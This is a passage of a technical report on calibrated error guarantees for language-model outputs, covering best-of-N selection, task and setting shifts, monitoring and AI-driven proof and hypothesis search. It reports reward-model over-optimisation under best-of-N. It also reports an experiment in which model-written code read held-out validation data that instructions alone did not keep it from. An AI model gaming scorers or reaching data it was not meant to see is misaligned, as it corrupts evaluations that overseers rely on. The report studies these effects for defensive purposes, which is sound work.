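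Simpler changes achieved part of the gain. Cutting the number of cutoffs from 20 to 5 raised the acceptance rate from 5% to 7%, and testing only the first cutoff in FS-floor's sequence gave 10%.

FS-floor doesn't control the share of issued certificates that are false, but it lowers that share by issuing more certificates. In the simulations where it issued a certificate at least 40% of the time, between 6% and 11% of its certificates were false. The simulation that sets the starting point also gives a rough forecast of how likely FS-floor is to issue a certificate, which a developer can use to decide whether labelling is worth paying for.

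### Why some experiments accept so much more than others

Using Conformal Alignment, Gui and colleagues accepted about 40% of LLaMA's answers at a 5% target. Balaji's standard certificate accepted almost nothing at the same target, whichever signal it used. The results are compatible because the experiments differed in several ways that favour Conformal Alignment.

The score was probably the most important difference. If a quarter of all answers are wrong, a method that accepts half of the right answers can accept only about 8% of the wrong ones to keep its error share at 5%. In simulations like Balaji's, this requires an AUC of about 0.84. Balaji's probes had AUCs between 0.67 and 0.82, and the signals based on word probabilities had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.75. The standard certificate's acceptance rate also tracked the AUC of the score more closely than the accuracy of the model. This is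 only suggestive with seven models, but it fits the simulations.

The largest calibration sets also differed in size, at 600 and 158 labels. Label counts can't fully explain the results, since Gui and colleagues' middle setting had 150. The type of guarantee also matters, because FDR control lets a method accept more answers than a high-probability bound does.

The results agree better where the conditions are similar. Balaji's best case was the probe on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, with an AUC of 0.82 and 154 calibration labels. With a 12% error target and an overall error of 16%, the standard certificate fired 62% of the time and accepted 39% of the answers on average. In a simulation of the same case, FS-floor fired 85% of the time and accepted 64%.

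More labels can't easily make up for a weak score. Balaji simulated FS-floor for a model that is wrong 16% of the time, again with a 12% target. When the score's AUC was 0.76, the procedure fired in most calibration sets once they had about 200 labels, and it accepted half of the answers once they had about 500. When the AUC was 0.66, it accepted fewer than half even with 3,000 labels. A developer in that position would probably gain more from a better verifier than from more labels.

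### Labels needed for a given target

The table uses the exact binomial test at 90% confidence. The second and third columns give the minimum number of accepted calibration answers needed, which assumes that none of them is wrong. The fourth column gives the number needed in the more realistic case where accepted answers are wrong at half the target rate, which means four errors in each row. The last two columns convert the fourth into a total number of labels, because the developer also has to label the answers that the rule rejects.

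These totals are minimums for planning. If the true selective error is half the target and the developer has exactly the number of accepted answers in the fourth column, the test passes only about 63% of the time. Raising that rate to 90% requires more than twice as many labels. Each label must come from a different prompt.

| Target error | No errors, one cutoff | No errors, 20 cutoffs | Errors at half the target, one cutoff | Total labels if the rule accepts half | Total labels if the rule accepts a fifth |
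|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 24 | 40 | 80 | 200 |
| 10% | 22 | 51 | 80 | 160 | 400 |
| 5% | 45 | 104 | 160 | 320 | 800 |
| 2% | 114 | 263 | 400 | 800 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 230 | 528 | 800 | 1,600 | 4,000 |

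## Experiments on guarantees under best-of-N selection and changed tasks

An error guarantee for a pass mark applies only to the pipeline that produced the calibration answers. In experiments, the error rate among accepted answers has often exceeded its target when researchers calibrated the mark on single answers but applied it to the best of 32, used it on a new kind of question, or changed one of the model's settings.

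### Why a mark set on single answers can fail for winners

Suppose a model gets every answer right on half of all prompts and every answer wrong on the other half. A right answer clears the pass mark 50% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. With one answer per prompt, the system accepts a right answer on 25% of prompts and a wrong one on 2.5%, so the selective error is 9%.

If the system now draws 32 answers and submits the one with the highest score, at least one answer clears the mark on nearly every easy prompt, but also on 81% of the hard prompts, as in the earlier example. The selective error rises to 45%, although the model, the scorer and the mark are unchanged. Rho and Lee measured this effect in their film-review test.

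A second effect can appear within a single prompt that gets both right and wrong answers. Let u be the share of the model's possible answers to the prompt that a given answer outscores. That answer beats N − 1 others with probability u^(N−1), so the winner's value of u has density N·u^(N−1). At N = 64, 47% of winners come from the top 1% of the model's answers to their prompt. A calibration set with one ordinary answer to each of 200 prompts contains about two answers from the top 1%, so it provides little evidence of the problem if most top-1% answers are wrong.

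### Early findings on reward models and unit tests

In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed that selecting harder on a reward model's score can keep raising the score while true quality falls. They called this over-optimisation. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports an example with a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, and an openly available reward model. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

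A pass-or-fail verifier has no extreme scores to exploit, but it has a limit of its own, which Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied with unit tests. Suppose a system keeps sampling answers to a prompt until one passes. Let s be the probability that a single answer is right, t the probability that a right answer passes, and f the probability that a wrong one does. Each attempt has three possible outcomes:

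- A right answer passes, with probability st.
- A wrong answer passes, with probability (1 − s)f.
- The answer fails, and the system tries again under the same odds.

The answer that finally passes is therefore right with probability

st / (st + (1 − s)f),

however many samples the system draws. Extra samples only make it less likely that the system ends with no answer. The table shows this ceiling for a verifier that passes 95% of right answers.

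| Single answers that are right | Ceiling if 5% of wrong answers pass | If 1% pass | If 0.1% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 91.3% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 16.1% | 49.0% | 90.6% |

The 16.1% in the bottom row comes from the base-rate example at the start of the report, where 84% of the candidates that passed were bad. A proof checker that never passes a wrong proof has f = 0 and a ceiling of 100%.

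Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling on accuracy for two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and the much larger test suites of the extended versions to judge whether programs were correct. Weaker models had lower ceilings because a larger share of their programs that passed the original tests were wrong. Several models would have been less accurate with unlimited attempts than GPT-4o was with one. These models are now old, and a subset of tasks with poor tests caused much of the effect. The formula still applies to any model and any verifier that makes mistakes.

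They also calculated the best number of attempts when a wrong program that passes does harm. It was often five or fewer, even when computation was free, and it could be zero when a wrong program did more harm than a right one did good. The formula helps explain why. If a wrong program does c times as much harm as a right one does good, each further attempt on a prompt is worth st − c(1 − s)f on average. With t = 95%, f = 5% and c = 4, an attempt is worth +0.375 on a prompt where half the answers are right and −0.085 where a tenth are. This value doesn't change after a failure, so on any one prompt the system should either continue until something passes or never start. But the operator doesn't know which prompts are hard, and the prompts that remain after several failures are mostly hard ones, where another attempt can do more harm than good.

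### When wrong answers have the highest scores

With a numerical score, best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that going from one sample to two helps if a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. It also shows that with very many samples, success depends only on the upper tails of the score distributions for right and wrong answers.

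| A right answer usually outscores a wrong one | The very highest scores belong to | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right answers | Rises |
| No | Right answers | Falls, then rises |
| Yes | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls |
| No | Wrong answers | Falls |

Developers commonly grade reward models by how often they score the better of two answers higher. This tests the first column but provides little information about the second.

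If both groups' scores are normally distributed, the third row applies when right answers have the higher mean and wrong answers have the larger standard deviation. The highest wrong score then catches up with the highest right score at roughly

N = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

With standard deviations of 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, this is about 7 samples if the means differ by 1, 90 if they differ by 1.5, and 3,000 if they differ by 2. The formula ignores how common right answers are, so it gives the rough scale of the peak, not its exact location. The peak is hard to predict because a modest error in the estimated means can move it by a factor of ten or more.

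Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score the pools of 10,000 answers per problem that Brown and colleagues had published. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out. This matches the third row.

Actual declines in accuracy are less common at the values of N that most systems use. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was right at least as often as the average answer. All six exceptions were on MBPP+, the extended version of the Python benchmark. For three of those six reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, choosing among several programs was less accurate than taking one at random, by 8 to 17 percentage points at N = 32.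 In a separate test with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, none of four reward models produced a statistically clear decline when it saw both the question and the answer.

These results are compatible with the wider spread that Yano and colleagues found, because the turning point can lie at thousands of samples, beyond what a pool of 32 or 256 can show. An average over all problems can also hide a fall in accuracy on some problems when accuracy rises on others.

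The effect of best-of-N also depends on how the scoring errors are distributed. Suppose, as before, that the score is true quality plus error, and that quality has an upper limit and the error is unrelated to quality. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that with normally distributed errors, best-of-N never gets worse as N grows. With heavy-tailed errors, where very large mistakes are much more common, a high enough score gives almost no information about quality, and the winner ends up no better than a random answer. If the errors are largest for bad answers, even normally distributed errors can make the winner worse than a random answer.

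### Auditing the top scores with labels

Before raising N, a developer can check whether doing so is likely to reduce accuracy. The developer takes a set of prompts, each with K scored candidates labeled right or wrong, and compares the accuracy of the few highest scorers for each prompt with the accuracy of all the candidates. If the top scorers are less accurate, sampling more is likely to hurt.

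The labelled pool of K candidates also gives the accuracy of best-of-N for every N up to K, without drawing more answers. In a random subset of N candidates, the candidate ranked j-th from the bottom of the pool is selected with probability C(j − 1, N − 1)/C(K, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the top candidate this equals N/K, so in a pool of 32 it is selected from a quarter of all subsets of 8. Averaging the labels with these weights gives the accuracy at each N, and the developer can cap N at the value with the highest accuracy.

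Gui, Shao and colleagues set the cap on one half of the prompts and tested it on the other, then swapped them. The cap produced a clear gain in nine of the 130 tests, eight of them on MBPP+. The audit identified those nine cases with an AUC of 0.983, but the ordinary measure of how well a reward model ranks answers did about as well, at 0.972. In the six combinations with inaccurate top scorers, the cap raised accuracy over best-of-32 by 9.2 percentage points on average.

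The audit can't certify any N larger than its pool of candidates per prompt. If wrong answers dominate only the top 0.1% of scores, a best-of-32 winner comes from that region 3% of the time and a best-of-1,000 winner 63% of the time, so an audit with 32 candidates per prompt could easily miss the problem. The audit estimates where accuracy peaks but doesn't bound the error of any accepted answer, so a system that uses the cap still needs a calibrated pass mark. Labels are easy to get when a program can grade every candidate, but 32 human labels per prompt would usually cost too much.

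### Stopping rules and penalties that need no labels

Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule for single prompts that uses only the scores:

1. Draw at least 32 answers and score them.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores. Treat the one with the higher mean as the right answers and the other as the wrong ones.
3. If the lower group has the larger standard deviation, use the formula above to estimate where the highest wrong score catches up.
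4. Stop once the number of samples reaches that estimate. Otherwise keep drawing until the budget runs out.

The rule was more accurate than ordinary best-of-N and used fewer samples on problems where extra samples lowered best-of-N's accuracy. It brought no gain on problems where accuracy kept rising with N.

The second step assumes that right answers score higher on average. If a reward model scores a common mistake above the right answer, the rule swaps the two groups and the estimate becomes meaningless, but the swap can't be detected from the scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues tried a different label-free signal, the spread of the highest scores, which did worse than guessing at predicting where a cap would help (an AUC of 0.355). They note that the overall distribution of scores doesn't determine whether right or wrong answers are at the top.

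Yu and colleagues change the score instead. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the language model. The network predicts these features poorly on unusual answers, so its error measures how unusual an answer is. The method subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward. Training requires prompts and sampled answers but no labels.

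On GSM8K, accuracy with the penalised score peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512, where accuracy with the plain reward model had fallen to 71.5%. The network had been trained only on GSM8K prompts, but the penalty also helped on BigBench-Hard, raising accuracy at N = 512 from 1.7% to 11.0%. Choosing the least unusual answer without using the reward model gave 22.1%, so including the reward model lowered accuracy on that benchmark. The penalty relies on unusual answers being more likely to be wrong, which may not hold for problems that need an original solution.

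### A certified threshold under best-of-32

Balaji tested what happens to a certified threshold when the system selects its best answer from several. The experiment used two 4-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-4B, on GSM8K problems that the scorers had never seen. It used 32 solutions per problem, with 149 problems for Qwen3.5-4B and 243 for Qwen3-4B. The target for each model was its error rate on the earlier training problems, which was 16% for Qwen3.5-4B and 10% for Qwen3-4B. On the new problems, 20% and 11% of individual solutions were wrong, so accepting every solution would have missed both targets.

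Balaji randomly split the problems in half 1,000 times. Each time, he set the threshold using single solutions to one half, then applied it to the best of N solutions to each problem in the other half, for N from 1 to 32. A second version used best-of-N winners for calibration too, as in whole-pipeline calibration. The table shows the four main cases. The error columns give the error among accepted answers divided by the target, counting only the splits that produced a certificate. The last column gives the acceptance rate after calibrating on best-of-32 winners.

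| Model and score | Splits with a certificate | Error/target, N = 1 | N = 8 | N = 32 | Accepted after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 4.5% | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.52 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, word probabilities | 9.3% | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.12 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, word probabilities | 3.1% | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.25 | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 13.6% | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 22.2% |

In the first row, the accepted best-of-32 answers were wrong about 15% of the time, compared with 11% for a single unfiltered answer. The exact ratios are uncertain because only 45 of the 1,000 splits in that row produced a certificate, and every split reused the same 243 problems.

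Across all splits, including those with no certificate, the error among accepted answers exceeded the target at most 5.6% of the time, well under the nominal 10%. This failure rate was low because the procedure seldom accepted any answers, another effect of its low firing probability, so a developer who looked only at the failure rate would have missed the problem.

Calibrating on the answers selected by best-of-N restores exchangeability, so the guarantee holds at every N. But in three of the four cases, the recalibrated procedure accepted at most 0.5% of answers. On Qwen3-4B, selecting the solution with the highest probe score made accuracy about 3 points lower at N = 32 than at N = 1. The selected solutions were then wrong more often than the target allowed, and all had high scores, so the score probably did little to separate correct solutions from incorrect ones.

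In the fourth case, the probe was better at recognising right solutions. Its AUC on Qwen3.5-4B was 0.82 in the main experiments, compared with 0.71 for the probe on Qwen3-4B and 0.73 or less for word probabilities. Balaji reports that choosing the solution it scored highest out of 32 therefore cut the error rate from 20% to 12%. This is below the 16% target, so even a rule that accepted every winner would have met it, and the procedure only had to confirm this from 74 calibration problems. (The paper's table gives a gain of 3.8 points instead of 7.7, which would put the error rate at about the target. Either gain makes the target easier to meet than before.) Recalibration can show whether best-of-N still meets the target, but it doesn't make a weak score better at recognising right solutions.

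A developer who already has labels for single answers can, in principle, reweight them by the density N·u^(N−1) from above instead of labelling winners. This requires knowing where each labelled answer ranks among the model's answers to the same prompt, so the developer has to draw and score more answers but not label them. Reweighting is inefficient because a few answers get nearly all the weight. The effective number of labels is the actual number times (2N − 1)/N², so at N = 32, 1,000 labelled single answers are equivalent to about 62 labelled winners.

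### Moving a threshold to another task

Balaji also applied scorers and thresholds set on GSM8K, unchanged, to the same models' answers on other benchmarks, which covered school science, common-sense questions, multi-step reasoning, and logic puzzles. This gave 72 combinations across seven models and three scores.

The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 combinations where the model's overall error rate on the new task was above the target, and in none of the 27 where it was below. Of the five combinations that stayed within the target despite a higher overall error rate, two had almost no accepted answers. The other three involved the same model and benchmark, with an overall error rate of 20% and a target of 16%.

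On the new tasks, the error rate among accepted answers was typically 94% of the overall error rate, so the threshold had lost most of its ability to filter out wrong answers. The error rate exceeded its target by the most for OLMo-3-7B on logic puzzles. The target was 34%, but 62% of the answers that the probe's threshold accepted were wrong, compared with 63% of all the model's answers.

Reweighting the calibration set is a standard fix when the mix of questions changes. If hard questions make up 20% of the calibration set but 50% of real use, each hard example gets a weight of 2.5 and each easy one a weight of 0.625. The developer has to know both mixes or estimate them from unlabelled prompts, and the scores and error rates for each kind of question have to stay the same. Reweighting doesn't work when the calibration set contains nothing like the new questions, such as when it has only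 arithmetic problems and the new task is logic puzzles. The developer then needs labelled answers from the new task. A few dozen would give a rough estimate of the overall error rate, which in Balaji's results was a good guide to the error rate among accepted answers.

### False claims and a borrowed calibration set

Changes in how the system writes its answers can matter as much as changes in the questions. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a method that splits an answer into separate claims, scores each one and deletes those below a calibrated threshold. The method is meant to guarantee, with a chosen probability, that every remaining claim is true, and an answer with no claims left counts as true.

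The researchers calibrated a threshold on a small published set of GPT-4 answers with human labels, then applied it to answers from much smaller open models. The share of fully true answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was strict or the questions were mathematics problems. Some scorers still met the target with one model, but they kept far fewer true claims and were less reliable with other models. Calibrating on answers from the model in use removes the mismatch, but the developer has to label new answers whenever the model changes.

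In a second test, Chen and colleagues replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones written by a language model. The share of fully true answers dropped sharply as the share of false claims rose from 10% to 50%. They then tried adding false claims to the calibration set too. When a quarter of the claims in the test answers were replaced, replacing only a tenth in the calibration set still left the method far below its target. Replacing a quarter or more brought it back up but left many more answers empty. To use this fix, users must either estimate well how common such claims will be in use, or overestimate it and return fewer answers.

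### A change of temperature or precision

A model can also score the same question differently after a routine change of settings. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable outputs, and halving it squares the probabilities before rescaling them to sum to one. Suppose the model gives three options probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and a calibrated rule keeps every option with at least 10%. At half the temperature, the probabilities become 91%, 7% and 2%, so the rule drops the second option even if it is right.

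Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer, when a model runs at different settings from those used for calibration. They tested eight models with up to about 7 billion parameters at twelve settings, combining four temperatures with three levels of numerical precision, which operators often reduce to save memory. The target coverage was 90%. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, with the models running at low temperature and 4-bit precision, coverage was 90.2% when calibration used the same setting. It averaged 63.9% when calibration used the other eleven settings and 50.8% when it used the worst setting for each model.

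The loss was smaller on common-sense questions, where average coverage fell from 91.2% to 82.7%. On other benchmarks, coverage sometimes rose above its target. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple ordering of the settings that predicted the size or direction of the change. Pooling calibration data from all the settings didn't solve the problem, and gave 68.6% coverage on MMLU-Pro.

Their simplest repair is to calibrate separately for every setting and always use the most cautious of the resulting thresholds. This brought coverage back to its target in nearly all cases but made the sets larger. For a rule that accepts or rejects answers, the equivalent is to use the strictest pass mark, which accepts fewer answers. The repair requires a complete list of the settings the system might use and calibration scores for each one. With multiple-choice questions, the developer can reuse the same labels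 across settings, but free-text answers change with the settings and need new labels. An operator who records the current settings can avoid much of the increase in set size by using the threshold that matches them.

### Agents that read one another's answers

In some systems, models see each other's answers before giving their own. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated prediction sets for 90% coverage on four open models that each answered multiple-choice questions without seeing other models' answers. When the models first read messages in which all their peers gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell to 74%. It rose to about 94% when the peers disagreed or all gave the right answer.

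Reweighting by question can't correct this. The questions are the same during calibration and use, so every weight equals one, and only the model's scoring of the options changes. A developer could instead calibrate on answers that the models give after reading their peers' answers, but would have to know how often the peers will be unanimously wrong. Each model's separate error rate isn't enough to calculate this, because different models' errors are correlated. At the rates Hu and Su measured, average coverage stays at 90% or more if the peers are unanimously wrong on at most about a fifth of the questions, though coverage on those questions can still fall below 90%.

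### What monitoring can detect

Monitoring can catch changes that nobody anticipated, but it usually needs fresh labels. On GSM8K, the probe's threshold for OLMo-3-7B accepted an average of 34% of answers, and about 23% of those were wrong. On the logic puzzles it accepted 35%, but 62% of those were wrong, so monitoring the acceptance rate alone would not have revealed the higher error rate.

The number of labels needed depends on how small a change the operator needs to detect. With a one-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detection, about 20 labelled accepted answers are enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 34% to 62%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15%, roughly the size of the largest failure in Balaji's best-of-N experiment, takes about 250. Repeating the test as new labels arrive requires a sequential version, which usually needs somewhat more labels. The labelled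 answers must be a random sample of those the system accepted, because user complaints would miss errors that users don't recognise.

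## Records from AI systems that search for proofs, hypotheses and drugs

Unlike a benchmark, a real search has no answer key, so someone has to check what the system returns, using experts, a proof checker, fresh data or a laboratory test.

### The 700 Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website that marks each one as open or solved. In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team ran an AI agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give the counts at each stage:

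- Aletheia's own verifier, which reads proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, passed 212 answers.
- Human mathematicians marked 12 of these as ambiguous and graded the other 200.
- They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct.
- Of the 63, only 13 addressed the problem that Erdős meant.
- Of the 13, eight already had solutions in the literature and five seemed to be new.

For the 200 graded answers, the false discovery proportion (the share of bad answers in this one batch) depends on what counts as success:

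| Standard for success | Answers that meet it | False discovery proportion |
|---|---|---|
| The argument is correct | 63 | 68.5% |
| It also addresses the intended problem | 13 | 93.5% |
| It is also new | 5 | 97.5% |
| It also settles the whole problem | 2 | 99.0% |

Depending on how one counts the 12 ambiguous answers, the first figure could be anywhere from 65% to 70%.

The 50 answers that were correct but missed the intended problem were often trivial. Some problems contained a misprint or an omission. More often, Aletheia used the wrong meaning of a technical term because nobody had given it the website's definitions. In one case, it correctly solved a fairly hard problem that the website had copied accurately from a paper by Erdős, but outside experts pointed out that Erdős's own wording was flawed.

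Novelty was also hard to establish. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" on the website roughly means that at least one mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one. Aletheia found published solutions to five of the 13 problems. For three others, it produced its own argument, and the team later found an earlier solution. Further literature searches reduced the number of apparently new results from a peak of nine to five, and Feng and colleagues describe their classification as an upper bound on novelty.

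Mathematicians, mostly not specialists in the relevant fields, first cut the list to 27 candidates, which specialists then examined. The slowest step was checking whether a solution already existed and whether the answer addressed the intended problem. Overall, the team reviewed about 16 answers for each one that addressed the intended problem, and 42 for each new one.

The 200 grades would not be enough to certify a stricter AI screen. Only 13 answers addressed the intended problem, so even if a score ranked those 13 above all the others, the strongest guarantee possible with 90% confidence would be an error rate of at most 16%.

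These figures come from a system that is now a year old. AI systems have since solved some of the most famous Erdős problems, including the unit distance conjecture.

### Searches with an exact checker

A proof assistant such as Lean can check the logic of a proof. The AI system writes its proof in a formal language, and a program called the kernel checks every step. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five AI models this way on 68 conjectures, which Bloom chose from 652 open Erdős problems for their difficulty and interest. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none.

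The checker accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the stated conjecture or its negation, assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and passes when the kernel rechecks it from scratch. If success means a valid proof, the false discovery proportion is zero.

With an exact checker, extra candidates cost money but don't raise the risk of accepting a wrong proof. Adamczewski and Bloom gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it resolved three more conjectures. It also completed 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures without resolving any. These attempts required no correction for multiple testing, but the computation cost more than $220,000.

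Exact checking can also reject a correct argument if the model fails to write it in Lean, which is more likely when the argument relies on known results that Lean's library lacks. The benchmark scores may therefore substantially underestimate the models' mathematical ability.

A valid formal proof can still address the wrong problem or repeat a known result, a distinction that Jiang, Liang and colleagues emphasise throughout their survey, *From Solvers to Research* (2026). Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier search over 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, which resolved nine. The nine statements came from seven problems. No proof contained a logical error, but the proofs unambiguously settled only four of the seven. For the other three (43%), they covered some of the parts, a variant of the problem, or particular readings of the word "density".

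Misstated problems can be more common among the problems a system solves than among those it attempts. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests models on 492 conjectures about integer sequences that an AI system had translated into Lean. According to the paper, some translations are probably wrong, and the wrong ones are likely to be easier to resolve. Suppose 5% of 1,000 statements are mistranslated, and a system resolves half of those but only 5% of the rest. It then resolves 25 mistranslated statements and about 48 correctly translated ones, so about a third of its valid proofs are of mistranslated statements.

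A human reviewed all 44 conjectures that an earlier system had resolved and found no mistranslations. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom reviewed every machine-translated statement. He also favoured problems that mathematicians have studied closely for decades, which makes an overlooked solution less likely.

### Systems that test hypotheses on data

No exact checker exists for a claim such as "longer counterarguments are more persuasive", so AI systems that search for such claims rely on statistical tests. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) describes ExperiGen, which proposes patterns in text and images and then tests them. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, which runs a series of experiments on one hypothesis. The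 table compares both systems with Sargsyan's software and with DISCO, an auditing method by Madras and colleagues.

| System | What counts as a test | Are discarded attempts counted? | Error it aims to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExperiGen | One revision of an initial idea | Yes within one idea, but other ideas don't count | False acceptance of one idea |
| Sargsyan's software | One hypothesis that yields a p-value | Yes, except for runs that crash | FDR over the whole sequence |
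| POPPER | One experiment on a hypothesis | Yes for completed experiments | False acceptance of one hypothesis |
| DISCO | One behaviour that the auditor queries | Yes, including those abandoned early | FDR over all behaviours |

**ExperiGen** tests an idea, revises it based on the result and tests it again, for up to T rounds. It accepts a version only if the p-value is below α/T, which is 0.0125 for α = 0.05 and four rounds. This Bonferroni correction accounts for the revisions of one idea but not the number of ideas, so the chance of at least one false acceptance still grows as the system tries more ideas. The correction also doesn't account for the system testing each revision on the same data it used to make that revision.

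Sengupta and colleagues partly address this by checking the accepted hypotheses on held-out data. Data scientists who reviewed the hypotheses rejected fewer than 5% of ExperiGen's, compared with 20% to 25% of those from earlier methods. These rates measure whether reviewers found a hypothesis convincing, not whether it would replicate.

Multiple-testing corrections cannot fix confounding, as one rejected hypothesis shows. In the US Congress, the majority party uses the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" more than the minority does, and 95% of the speeches analyzed came from sessions with a Republican majority. An earlier method had therefore found that the phrase predicts a Republican speaker, with a p-value below 0.001. The effect disappeared when ExperiGen took the session into account.

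Sargsyan's software uses LORD, an online method that decides on each hypothesis as it arrives. LORD treats the FDR target as a budget. Each test uses some of it, and each discovery adds some back. In an example with a 5% target, the first threshold is 0.00027. A p-value of 0.00009 passes, which raises the second threshold to 0.00247. The next p-value, 0.048, would pass an ordinary 5% test but fails here. The program that runs the test also updates the budget, so the AI system can't test a hypothesis without drawing on it. LORD has lower power than uncorrected testing. In Sargsyan's simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, it found 29% of the true effects, while uncorrected testing found 64%.

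A run that crashes counts as "no result". This is harmless if the crash has nothing to do with the validation data, which the AI's code isn't supposed to see. Telling the AI not to look at this data may not be enough to keep its code from reading it. When Sargsyan prompted a model to load any validation data it could find, the model's code read the validation file in every working run, but it could not do so in any run where the operating system had removed the file from the code's environment.

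Correct accounting also can't make an invalid test valid. One common test treats results from overlapping subsets of the data as independent. In Sargsyan's check, it rejected 37% of true null hypotheses at a nominal 5% level. In a case study on classifying wines, it produced three discoveries that passed even LORD's strict thresholds. A valid test on separate data supported none of them.

**POPPER** turns the p-value from each experiment into an e-value and multiplies the e-values together. It accepts the hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α. In a published example about whether the gene ZAP70 regulates an immune signalling molecule, the e-value is 0.5/√p:

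| Experiment | p-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Failed to run | – |
| 4 | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

Huang and colleagues write that POPPER records a failed experiment and moves on. But if the failed third experiment had left the product unchanged, the final product would be about 61. The published figure is consistent with giving that experiment a p-value of 1, which halves the product. Either way, the product exceeds 20, the threshold for α = 0.05.

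POPPER's guarantee covers one hypothesis at a time. If a system ran POPPER on 1,000 false hypotheses at α = 0.1, it could accept up to 100 of them on average. The e-value form of the Benjamini–Hochberg rule (e-BH) could control the false discovery rate across all 1,000, but accepting ten hypotheses at a 10% target would require each to have an e-value of at least 1,000. At α = 0.1, POPPER stops when the e-value reaches 10, so it would have to keep experimenting for much longer.

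The guarantee also requires each experiment to test something that follows from the null hypothesis. Suppose a gene has no effect on a disease but is more active in older people, who also get the disease more often. Comparing the gene's activity in patients and healthy people would then produce small p-values, and repeating the comparison would add to the misleading evidence.

**DISCO** searches for patterns in a model's behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English. Ordinary e-BH requires the auditor to set a limit on the number of hypotheses before the search starts. With a limit of 100 and a target false discovery rate of 10%, accepting four behaviours requires each to have an e-value of at least 250. If the auditor tests only 40 hypotheses, a limit of 40 would have reduced that threshold to 100.

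Setting the limit after seeing the results can break the guarantee, because the results may have influenced how many behaviours the auditor tested. DISCO therefore restricts what the auditor sees when choosing the next behaviour. In the version with the strongest guarantee, the auditor sees only a rough category for the strength of the evidence so far, not the model's outputs. DISCO can then use the actual number tested, with a small adjustment. In tests by Madras and colleagues, DISCO found more true behaviours than comparable methods with a fixed limit.

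A correction for multiple testing doesn't always have to count discarded ideas. In a simpler method that Madras and colleagues also tested, an AI auditor uses half of its queries to search freely and produce a shortlist. The system then tests only the shortlist, using new queries. Because the new queries played no part in choosing the shortlist, the correction needs to cover only the ideas on it, even if the auditor dropped hundreds of others.

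### Drug screening

Drug discovery suits conformal selection because a laboratory test, or assay, later reveals whether each selected molecule works. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) defines a false discovery here as a selected drug whose measured response doesn't exceed a chosen threshold. The assays therefore show each batch's false discovery proportion, apart from measurement error. Controlling the FDR limits only the average of this proportion, so a team that can afford only one round of assays may still get a batch with a high proportion of false discoveries.

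The main difficulty is that chemists often want to search among molecules unlike those they have already tested. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, measured the effect on 4,200 molecules with known lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water). They grouped the molecules by scaffold, the core structure of rings, and trained a model on molecules from some of the groups. They then used conformal selection to look for molecules with high lipophilicity among scaffolds that were not in the training data.

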